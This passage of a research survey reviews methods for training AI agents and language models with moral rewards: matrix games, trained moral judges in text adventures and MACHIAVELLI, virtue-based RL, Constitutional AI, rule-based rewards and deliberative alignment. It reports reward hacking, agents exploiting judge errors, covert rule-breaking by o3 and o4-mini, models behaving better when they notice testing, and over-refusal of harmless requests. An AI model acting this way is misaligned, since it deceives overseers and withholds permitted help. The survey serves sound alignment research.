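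The prompt showed the payoff table and the previous round, and called the moves "action1" and "action2". Any other answer carried a penalty of 6. The prompt did not mention cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model could not just reproduce text about the game from its training data. The question in the prompt was which action would achieve the highest possible score in points, so the moral rewards trained the model to act against the literal request. This is a harder test than asking it to be fair.

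Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five rounds per episode against a tit-for-tat opponent or three against a second model that was learning at the same time. The researchers averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds. Against tit-for-tat, the four rewards had clearly different effects:

- The model trained on its own points learned to defect almost always.
- The model trained on the sum of points learned to cooperate, and so reached mutual cooperation.
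- The model trained on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which its reward did not require.
- The model trained on both its own points and the penalty split its moves about evenly between cooperating and defecting, but avoided defecting against a cooperator.

The results were similar when the opponent was a second learning model, though the models trained on the sum of points or on the combined reward defected slightly more.

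The selfish model probably defected because training credited each answer only with the points from that round, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. A player that gave enough weight to later rounds would do better by cooperating with tit-for-tat. Since the selfish model had no incentive to cooperate, the moral rewards must have caused the cooperation in the other models.

Tennant and colleagues also rewarded some models for their own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for the other 500. These models partly unlearned their selfishness, but cooperated less than models given a moral reward from the start. The paper describes the two groups' play in later tests as similar, but reports that the models that switched fell further short of the best possible moral reward.

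The untrained model is a poor baseline because it mostly failed to answer with a permitted label, even when prompted to care about a moral value. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models from three providers and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But incentives and further training can weaken that bias. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which adds strong moral contexts to repeated games, no model behaved morally throughout when its incentives favoured acting otherwise, and models often made the immoral choice in the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes initially cooperative models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial models. An explicit moral reward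 may therefore be most useful for preserving cooperation while a model trains on something else.

### Transfer to other games

A model that cooperates in its training game may have learned to raise the players' total payoff, or only to cooperate. Telling which requires games where cooperating does not give the highest total. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, with the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. Besides the stag hunt and chicken, they used Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, and "defective coordination", where both players do best if both defect.

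They scored the models by moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the agent obtained. For the utilitarian reward, the table gives the total payoffs and the regret from always cooperating with an opponent that cooperates half the time. Regret is shown as a share of the highest total. The last column gives the lowest average regret any player could achieve against that opponent.

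| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Regret if the agent always cooperates | Lowest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 88% | 50% |

In four of the five games, a player who always cooperates does as well as possible against a random opponent. Only the fifth, defective coordination, distinguishes a utilitarian from a player who always cooperates, because cooperating produces an average total of 1 per round and defecting produces an average of 4.

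The utilitarian model failed this test. It cooperated almost every time in every game, regardless of its opponent's last move. Its measured regret was lower in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, higher in the three coordination games, and especially high in defective coordination. This matches the pattern in the table for an agent that always cooperates. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model became biased towards cooperation because cooperating was always the best move in training.

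The problem is the choice of training game, not the utilitarian formula, which favours defection in defective coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" earn the same reward, so training could not favour the former, and "always cooperate" is simpler. A designer could mix in games where the two strategies differ. With equal shares of the prisoner's dilemma and defective coordination, and a random opponent, always cooperating would earn an average reward of 3 per round and always defecting 3.5. A model that used the payoffs to maximise the total would average 4.5.

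The deontological model did better by its own standard. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games and mostly defected after a defection, which is evidence that it had learned a conditional rule and was not just repeating one move. But the rule ignores payoffs, so applying it to a new payoff table is not much of an achievement. In defective coordination, the rule even stops serving its purpose, because "defecting" there is how the players help each other. The utilitarian model had equally low deontological regret, since an agent that always cooperates can never break the norm against defecting on a cooperator.

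*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model generalises, and that rewarding only the final move makes it hard to see how the model reached its decision. Some later projects also reward the reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), for example, trains three models and compares such a reward with one based on Tennant and colleagues' combination of points and moral penalties.

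### Swapped labels

The similarity between the prompts matters even more than the similarity between the games. In a further test, Tennant and colleagues restored the original labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The selfish model then looked very moral, and the models with moral training looked worse. The selfish model had learned to answer "action2" and kept doing so when that answer helped its opponent. The payoff table in the prompt showed the new meanings, but the models did not take them into account.

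Position in the table had a similar effect. When the researchers used new labels but reversed the order of both the rows and the columns, the selfish model again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. It kept choosing the action in the same position as before. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

These results cast doubt on the successful transfer to "action3" and "action4". A model could pass by treating the lower number as the old "action1", without understanding either game. Tennant and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss the models' responses to prompts that mention a game but give no payoffs, which were much like their responses to the prisoner's dilemma. This could mean that the models applied their values to games in general, or that they had learned to pick the first of two numbered labels.

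Tests in ordinary language avoid some of these problems. One prompt offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean it alone. The models' choices were closer to random than in the original game, but the selfish model still leaned towards waiting and the moral models towards cleaning. This weak tendency is more interesting than near-perfect play with a payoff table, because the model has to connect the choice with helping somebody. But the prompt still used "action3" for the cooperative choice, so the habit of picking the lower number could explain part of the tendency.

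### Public goods games

The best evidence that game training can teach a model something more general comes from *Pedagogical Games*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier. It fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language, and tested them in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%. The test environments were so different from the games that the models are unlikely to have improved just by learning to respond to numbered labels in a payoff table.

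The improvement appeared after training on repeated public goods games, but not after training on games of reciprocity between two players. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which then grows and is shared equally. If there are four players and the pot doubles, each token contributed gives every player half a token, so the contributor loses half a token and the group as a whole gains one.

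One possible explanation is that a model can do well in a two-player game by copying its opponent's last move, but a group has no single opponent to copy. Whatever the explanation, the finding is a reason for caution about the 2025 results, because Gemma was trained on a two-player game, the kind of training that did not transfer here.

The environment's complexity also had to match the model's capability. Practice on games can make models do worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had models play a series of progressively harder games and found that their payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. In a different game, a four-player stag hunt, letting the players send each other a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. A designer who wants cooperation in one setting may therefore not need moral training.

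The 35% figure is the largest reduction found, not the average, and it still leaves about two-thirds of the harmful actions. An agent can also do less harm by doing less overall, so the reduction is more meaningful if the agent still completes its tasks. Even so, the result is some evidence that game training teaches a model more than which label to pick.

It is not yet clear whether the model acquired a concern for other people's welfare or a broad habit of cooperating. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues through habit, so a habit would be a decent start, but a virtuous person also notices when the usual act would be wrong. Price-fixing would be a good test, because two sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. A model with a habit of cooperating would join in, while one that cared about everybody affected would refuse.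 The utilitarian reward in these studies would not teach a model to refuse, because it adds up only the players' points and leaves out the customers.

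## Trained moral judges as the source of reward

A matrix game has so few outcomes that a designer can write a moral reward in one line. A text adventure may accept thousands of different commands, and a chatbot's users can describe any predicament they like. For such settings, researchers train or prompt a language model to score how moral an action is, and then use the score to train the agent. This scoring model is a moral judge. The process has five steps:

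1. People, or another language model, label descriptions of actions as acceptable or wrong.
2. Developers train the judge to predict these labels.
3. They choose a threshold, the score above which an action counts as wrong.
4. They choose how much a wrong action weighs against the task reward.
5. The agent acts, the judge scores its actions, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.

Suppose an agent expects a return of 6 from stealing a guard's key and 4 from looking for another way out. On a scale from 0 (fine) to 1 (wrong), the judge scores the theft 0.9 and the search 0.2. If actions scored above a threshold of 0.5 incur a penalty of 10, the theft is worth −4 and the search is still worth 4, so the agent searches.

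Because most actions are harmless, even an accurate judge can penalise more harmless actions than wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 possible actions are wrong and the judge is right about 90% of both the wrong and the harmless actions, it flags 45 wrong actions and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the penalties then fall on harmless actions. A higher threshold for flagging reduces these false alarms but lets more wrong actions through.

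### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained on it. The hard test leaves out examples that a model could answer from superficial cues.

| Part | What the model predicts | Test | Hard test | Guessing |
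|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 57% | 38% | 6% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 60% | 31% | 6% |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour | 53% | 26% | 8% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 80% | 63% | 50% |
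| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | 90% | 63% | 50% |

In the first three parts, the model has to get a whole group of related examples right, which explains the low scores for guessing.

The utilitarian part covers only how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, not how to add up welfare across people. Its scores come from pairwise comparisons, through the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Some of the scores are absurd. The model gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 but winning $101,101 only 11.5, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. A judge can rank most pairs correctly and still be a poor reward, because an agent that maximises the score will look for cases the judge gets wrong.

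Hendrycks and colleagues considered the dataset large enough to test a model's moral knowledge but too small to teach that knowledge soundly. Researchers have used it to teach models anyway. High agreement with the labels is also the usual standard of success. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

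### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) applied a judge trained on ETHICS to agents playing 25 text adventures from the 1980s. To measure the agents' behaviour, students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally relevant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Theft counts as 2 and attempted theft as 1. An act counts as bad if any aspect of it is bad, even if something else might justify it.

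These labels were for testing only. During training, a RoBERTa-large judge scored each possible action, written as a short sentence beginning with "I". If the score passed the threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's return, which effectively banned it. This technique is called policy shaping because it changes the agent's choice directly without changing the reward. The researchers also tried the more familiar method of reward shaping, which subtracted a penalty of 0.5 from the reward.

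The immorality score in the table adds up the seriousness of all the bad acts towards others in an episode.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Judge, policy shaping without a threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Judge, reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Judge, policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels, reward shaping | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels, policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |
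| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The threshold helped because it removed noise. If two harmless actions score 0.05 and 0.30, a penalty of 10 times the score subtracts 0.5 and 3 from their rewards, which can easily reverse the agent's preference between them. With a threshold of 0.5, neither action receives a penalty.

Policy shaping worked better than reward shaping, but the penalties of 10 and 0.5 were so different that the comparison is hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward shaping also has the advantage of being able to take account of what an action led to. If a judge receives only "I open the valve", its score cannot reflect whether anyone is standing behind the valve.

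The paper reports a 64% reduction in immorality, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is 39%. About half of that fall comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and without them it is about 26%. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 shows how much the judge missed.

The finding that acting morally barely reduced the agents' performance is also weaker than it looks, because they completed less than 4% of the games and seldom reached the points where progress required harm. In the experts' playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so a more capable agent would face the conflict between scoring and morality far more often.

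### Points and harm in MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, makes the conflict easier to measure. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, killing and spying, as well as losses to other characters' welfare and gains in the player's power, including money and social influence. Pan and colleagues trained agents with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the estimated return of any action whose predicted harm passes a threshold.

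Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, wanted to steer agents without retraining them. They trained a separate judge for each kind of harm and mixed its preferences with those of an agent already trained for points:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_judge(a)

Here P is the probability of choosing action a, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the judge's influence. The table gives results for ten games, with violations and power scaled so that random play scores 100.

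| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for points, then steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Mujtaba and colleagues' method produces the fewest violations of any method without access to the true labels, and they conclude that it aligns agents better than earlier ones. But at α = 1 the agent's training has no influence, and the agent scores no more points than random play. The artificial conscience seems to offer a better trade-off between points and violations. It kept 93% of the points and removed 91% of the violations in excess of random play, whereas steering at α = 0.5 kept only 53% of the points.

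The formula helps to explain why steering hurts the agent's performance so much. If the trained agent would always kill a character, at α = 0.5 the steered agent still does so at least half the time, however badly the judge rates the action. Steering also disrupts harmless choices that the agent had learned to make well. Subtracting a large penalty only from flagged actions avoids both problems.

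Steering works better against a single kind of harm. The figures in the table average over agents that each had one target. Agents steered away from killing at α = 1 had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience. But reducing one harm can increase another. Killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games.

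An operator can change the target at any time, which is the method's main attraction but also a danger. When the researchers used the method in reverse on agents trained with the artificial conscience, deception and killing rose close to the levels of the agent trained only for points.

### Five moral foundations

A single immorality score doesn't show why an action is wrong. Sagar, in *Patronus*, a study from TU Delft, divides it into five scores based on moral foundations theory. According to this theory, people's moral judgments draw on separate concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The system, MFT Patronus, adjusts the estimated return Q of each action by

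Q − 10 × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

where vice and virtue are 0 or 1 for each foundation and the five weights w add up to 1. Sagar took weights for liberal, moderate and conservative agents from survey data on Americans. Care has a weight of 0.262 for the liberal agent and 0.195 for the conservative one, so an act that is merely harmful costs them 2.62 and 1.95.

Because virtues cancel vices, the formula can also reward harm. The liberal agent gets a penalty of 10 × (0.262 − 0.173) = 0.89 for hurting someone out of loyalty. The conservative agent gets a bonus of 0.07, because its weight for loyalty, 0.202, is slightly above its weight for care. Few conservatives would agree that this describes their views. The survey measured how much people endorse each foundation, not how much of one they would trade for another.

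Sagar trained agents on five of the Jiminy Cricket games. With equal weights, MFT Patronus completed 6.29% of the games, compared with 6.55% for the agent without a judge and 5.00% for the one with the ETHICS judge. It committed 0.03 vices per percentage point of progress, compared with 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. MFT Patronus used labels based on the games' annotations, while the ETHICS judge had only the wording of an action. Sagar also used these labels to score the agents, which favours the agent trained on them.

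The labels came from Qwen3-14B, an open language model. Three runs of the model gave almost identical labels, but when Sagar checked 150 labels, he fully agreed with only 70.7% and thought 19.3% were entirely wrong. In the game *Enchanter*, a warning from the program stops players from walking into danger, and the model labelled this as an act of care by the player. Agents collected many of these labels. When *Enchanter* is excluded, their apparent gain in virtue almost disappears, but the reduction in vice remains.

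The weights had a modest effect. The liberal agent did the least harm (0.79, against 0.83 for the moderate and 0.88 for the conservative), as its weights would predict. But 63.5% of all labels were for harm, so the test mostly covers that one foundation. Loyalty, authority and fairness came up too rarely to show whether their weights had any effect. Adjustable weights still improve transparency, because a user can read and change them.

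### Training on a theory's decisions and reasoning

*MoralReason* applies the approach to written dilemmas to try to teach a model a whole moral theory. It starts from 680 scenarios in which human annotators disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then worked through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the labels. In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. According to the labels, the utilitarian kills the enemy, and the other two refuse.

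The researchers kept the 171 scenarios where the three theories did not all agree, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They first taught Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained a separate copy for each theory. For each scenario, the model wrote four answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward had two parts:

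- 3 for the action that matches the theory's label, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear decision
- 0.3 for each word in the reasoning from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2

A wrong decision with plenty of keywords scores −1 + 2 = 1, while a right decision with none scores 3, so the model can't make up for a wrong choice by using the right vocabulary. But the keyword score doesn't measure reasoning, because seven listed words earn the full 2 points whether or not they form an argument.

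At test time the prompt mentioned no theory. The table shows the alignment scores, which add up to 1 across the three theories.

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue labels, best result | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

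The gains are 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. These are gains in softmax scores, which exaggerate small differences in how often a model matches each theory, so they can't be read as gains in the percentage of correct answers. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, a model that matches the three theories in 50%, 50% and 60% of cases would score about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, and a score of 0.964 would need a lead of only about 40 percentage points. The researchers also reported the best test score from any point in training, which makes the results look better than an untouched test set would. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

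Training on virtue ethics failed. The score fell during training and never exceeded its starting value. *MoralReason* attributes this to the model's existing preference for virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Overlap between the labels may be part of the reason. With two actions and three theories, at least two theories always favor the same action, so a model that follows virtue ethics perfectly also scores well on whichever theory agrees with it. A label for one decision also provides little information about character.

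The utilitarian result is good evidence that a small model can learn a consistent pattern of choice and apply it to new dilemmas of the same kind. But the pattern is Claude's reading of utilitarianism. Many utilitarians would refuse to kill the wounded soldier, because armies that kill prisoners make later wars worse. The trained model cannot learn about that dispute, because each scenario has only one utilitarian answer.

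### Judging the quality of reasoning

Newer work tries to reward reasoning more directly than by counting words. MoReBench pairs moral scenarios with criteria written by people, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) explains that these criteria let MoReBench evaluate the considerations and steps in an answer as well as the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the results.

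*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) turned this test into a reward. Calling GPT-5 throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a cheaper judge to imitate it. This judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main part of MoReBench, but only 69% of the time on the part about moral theories. Errors can enter when people write the criteria, when GPT-5 applies them, and when the cheaper judge imitates GPT-5.

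A model can even judge itself. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model argued about dilemmas, compared its own arguments in pairs and was rewarded for the winners. Its ratings of argument quality resembled those of human annotators, and training made its judgments more consistent. But its moral judgment did not improve on separate tests, which is unsurprising because people can argue well for terrible conclusions.

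Companies also train models with judges that apply the companies' written principles. Any judge becomes less reliable as an agent learns to exploit its errors.

### Whose judgments the labels contain

The ETHICS annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and the researchers discarded examples on which annotators disagreed. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and were included only if at least 95% of voters agreed. Even after this filtering, Indian annotators matched only 93.9% of the commonsense labels. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset on the same five subjects, widens the range of people consulted but also excludes examples on which annotators were split.

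Leaving out disputed cases gives cleaner labels, but the judge is then trained without examples of disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether their models were less certain about controversial stories than about clear ones. When comparing one of each, the best model was less certain about the controversial story 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent trained on such a judge may therefore receive a confident penalty for something that half the population accepts.

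The fullest argument about such labels concerns Delphi, a model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It matched 92.8% of the labels on new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. But it rated genocide as "okay" if it creates jobs, and practising the drums as okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the public website soon got racist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and the site added a disclaimer within days.

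Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that better accuracy would not fix the problems with training models to make moral judgments. Averaging many guesses works for the weight of an ox, which has one true answer, but a majority can be wrong about morality. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. They also object that a model that issues moral verdicts prescribes behaviour, whatever its designers intend, and that nobody is clearly accountable for the verdicts or available to debate them.

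Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi, like an opinion survey, describes what people think, and that treating its answers as binding would need further arguments, which they don't offer. They also point out that conflicting labels don't make the project incoherent, since philosophers who use reflective equilibrium start from conflicting intuitions too. They agree that judgments collected from the public contain prejudices, and propose correcting them with general principles of justice.

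The second reply seems right. The first is a fair defence of Delphi as research, but it does not cover using Delphi as a reward. Readers of a survey can disagree with the majority, whereas an agent trained on the majority's verdicts learns to act on them. Other researchers have already used Delphi to train agents in text games, and anyone who does so needs the arguments that Delphi's creators left out.

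Talat and colleagues would prefer ordinary safety features, which, like seat belts, need no moral understanding. That is good advice when the dangers are known in advance, but designers usually turn to a judge because they don't know them. A judge's rulings can at least be made easier to challenge. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, the judge, who can be a person or a group, gives feedback by naming the obligation the agent should have followed, not by assigning a score. The agent then prioritizes that obligation whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. Anyone who disagrees can see which obligation to dispute, but a mistaken ruling affects every similar case until someone challenges it.

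## Training character and written principles into language models

A moral judge scores actions one at a time, whereas virtue ethicists care about the character behind them. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning suits virtue ethics. A learning agent forms habits through practice, and in Aristotle's account such practice also brings practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. The researchers don't require the agent to have feelings or consciousness, and they define the virtue to fit the application. In a search-and-rescue robot, for example, bravery would be a settled tendency to balance risk and caution.

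They propose training such agents in role-playing games, mainly using the example of *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who checks documents. Correct decisions earn a salary, and mistakes cost money that the officer's family needs for food and rent. Some illegal entrants offer bribes, and some are spies whose entry has consequences only much later. The moral choices arise during routine work, so the player's habits matter more than any single decision. This is closer to virtue ethics than the virtue rewards in matrix games, which scored one move at a time.

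Stenseke built virtuous agents for a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by taking more from a shared resource but all of them lose if everyone does. As Vishwanath and colleagues describe the design, each agent combines separate neural networks that handle separate virtues. The virtues are dispositions, such as courage and generosity, that grow stronger or weaker with experience, and a higher-level reward represents flourishing. The agents learned to cope with the cooperation problem, but Stenseke chose both the virtues and the meaning of flourishing, so the agents only had to learn how strong each virtue should be.

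### Affinity-based learning

A designer can also leave the task reward alone and describe a virtuous policy for the agent to stay close to. This method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, maximises

E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected return and L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the "virtuous" template. The weight λ sets how much closeness to the template matters.

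Suppose an immigration officer can refuse a bribe or take it, and the template gives refusing a probability of 0.9. If taking the bribe is worth B more than refusing it, the best probability of refusing is 0.9 − B/(2λ), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula falls outside that range. B is negative if arrest is likely enough to make taking the bribe worse than refusing it.

| Weight λ | Bribe worth 1 more | Bribe worth 9 more | Bribe worth 1 less |
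|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuses 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 89% | 81% | 91% |

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) describes a test of the method in a simplified game modelled on *Papers, Please*, with various probabilities of arrest. It reports that the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, and approached the template's frequency when λ was large. Both results follow from the formula, so the test mainly confirms that the training works. The paper adds that the game had only one agent and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and template.

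The last column of the table shows a risk of copying a template too closely. With λ = 50, the officer takes 9% of bribes even when honesty pays better, because the template takes 10%. A better template would fix this, but good templates are hard to write. For example, nobody can list the probability of every sentence a virtuous chatbot might produce. RLHF usually includes a similar term, a penalty for moving far from the original model, which makes the original model the template whether or not it is virtuous.

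### Whether a number can train a virtue

Ghasemi and Crowley criticize earlier work for relying on rules or a single reward. They argue that rules tend to fail in ambiguous or changing conditions, and that an agent can follow them without forming lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and encourages the agent to game it. They want agents to learn from imperfect human or machine examples, with a separate reward for each virtue and an affinity term to keep the resulting habits stable. They also want designers to draw on more traditions, for example by translating the Daoist idea of *wu wei* into rewards for low-impact, reversible actions.

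In the system they propose, a filter first removes forbidden actions, and a router then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian one. To test for character, they would swap the agent's partners or reverse its incentives after training and check whether its behaviour persists. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. It also leaves the hardest moral decision, when to stop being virtuous and start maximising welfare, to a router that learns from social interaction.

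Some philosophers would object that a virtue reduced to a number is no longer a virtue. An honest person doesn't weigh each lie against what it would gain them, and Aristotle's virtuous person acts for the right reasons. Ghasemi and Crowley share part of this worry. They ask whether all these methods end up back at a single reward, and suggest that standard reinforcement learning may make this unavoidable. Affinity-based learning certainly does, so the officer will give up honesty for enough money. At λ = 5, the officer refuses most small bribes and takes every large one.

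One reply is that the score is part of the training, not part of the trained agent. A music teacher gives marks, but the pupil learns to play the piano. This seems right but incomplete, because a pupil can also learn just enough to get good marks, and the teacher can't tell from the marks which has happened. Developers can avoid part of this problem with language models by training them on reasons and descriptions of character as well as on scores.

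### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the first widely known method for training a language model on written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022):

1. A model with training only in helpfulness answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The developers show it a principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and ask it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. They do this four times.
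3. They fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a random principle.
5. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use its score for reinforcement learning.

The second stage used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. When the model reasoned step by step, it was almost always certain of its choice, so the researchers limited the probability it gave each response to between 40% and 60%. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of only about 0.4 between the two responses' scores.

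Human raters found the resulting model more harmless than an earlier one that learned harmlessness from human labels. It also tended to explain its objections, while the earlier model had often avoided the subject. But with too much training it began to scold users or reassure them with stock phrases, which was an early case of reward hacking by a model trained with a constitution.

People wrote the principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution and labelled the data on helpfulness, so co-founder Jared Kaplan overstated the model's independence when he described the constitution as a system that "supervises itself, based on a specific list of constitutional principles" (quoted in Çıtak, 2026, *Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles*). Each comparison used one randomly chosen principle, so conflicts between principles were averaged together with conflicts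 between raters.

The list of principles may matter less than expected. In 2023 Kundu, Bai and colleagues replaced it with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity, and found that large models generalised well from it. Longer lists still gave developers finer control over particular kinds of harm.

### Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

OpenAI wanted control of that finer kind, for example over how a model refuses. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke each policy into simple statements that a language model can check, such as "contains an apology" or "uses judgmental language". The total reward is

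helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where φ is the checking model's probability that a statement is true of the answer and w is the statement's weight. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a scolding refusal 1.0 and a polite one 0.8. With a weight of −0.5 for judgmental language and 0.3 for a brief apology, the scolding refusal gets 0.5 and the polite one 1.1. The researchers fitted the weights so that better answers scored higher on a small set of synthetic examples.

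One experiment compared rule-based rewards with training on human safety labels. The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers in the test but wrongly refused about 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided each kind of error about 97% of the time. Its combined score was 97.1 out of 100, against 91.7 for the model trained on human labels. This is strong evidence for using rules where developers know exactly what a good answer looks like, as they do for refusals but not for comforting someone in grief.

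In this method, the model never reads the rules and has to infer them from its rewards. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) instead gave a reasoning model the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policies and had it think through them before answering. A judge selected the best results. The researchers then deleted the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what was left, so that it learned to recall the policies by itself. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge could read the policies but not the model's reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to make it look good.

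OpenAI's o1, which had this training, scored 0.88 on a test that counts only the most effective jailbreaks for each request, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 0.37. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the policies. A later study by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) isolates the effect better. It used deliberative alignment to teach o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. Across a wide range of new tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this made them behave better.

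### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the description had been used in training. Anthropic published the full text, more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and issued the current version on October 29, 2026.

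| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The model | People, including staff, developers and policymakers |
| Fixed rules | A few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons | Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers cannot override |
| Other conduct | Judgment, guided by values and the reasons for them | Defaults that users and developers can change |
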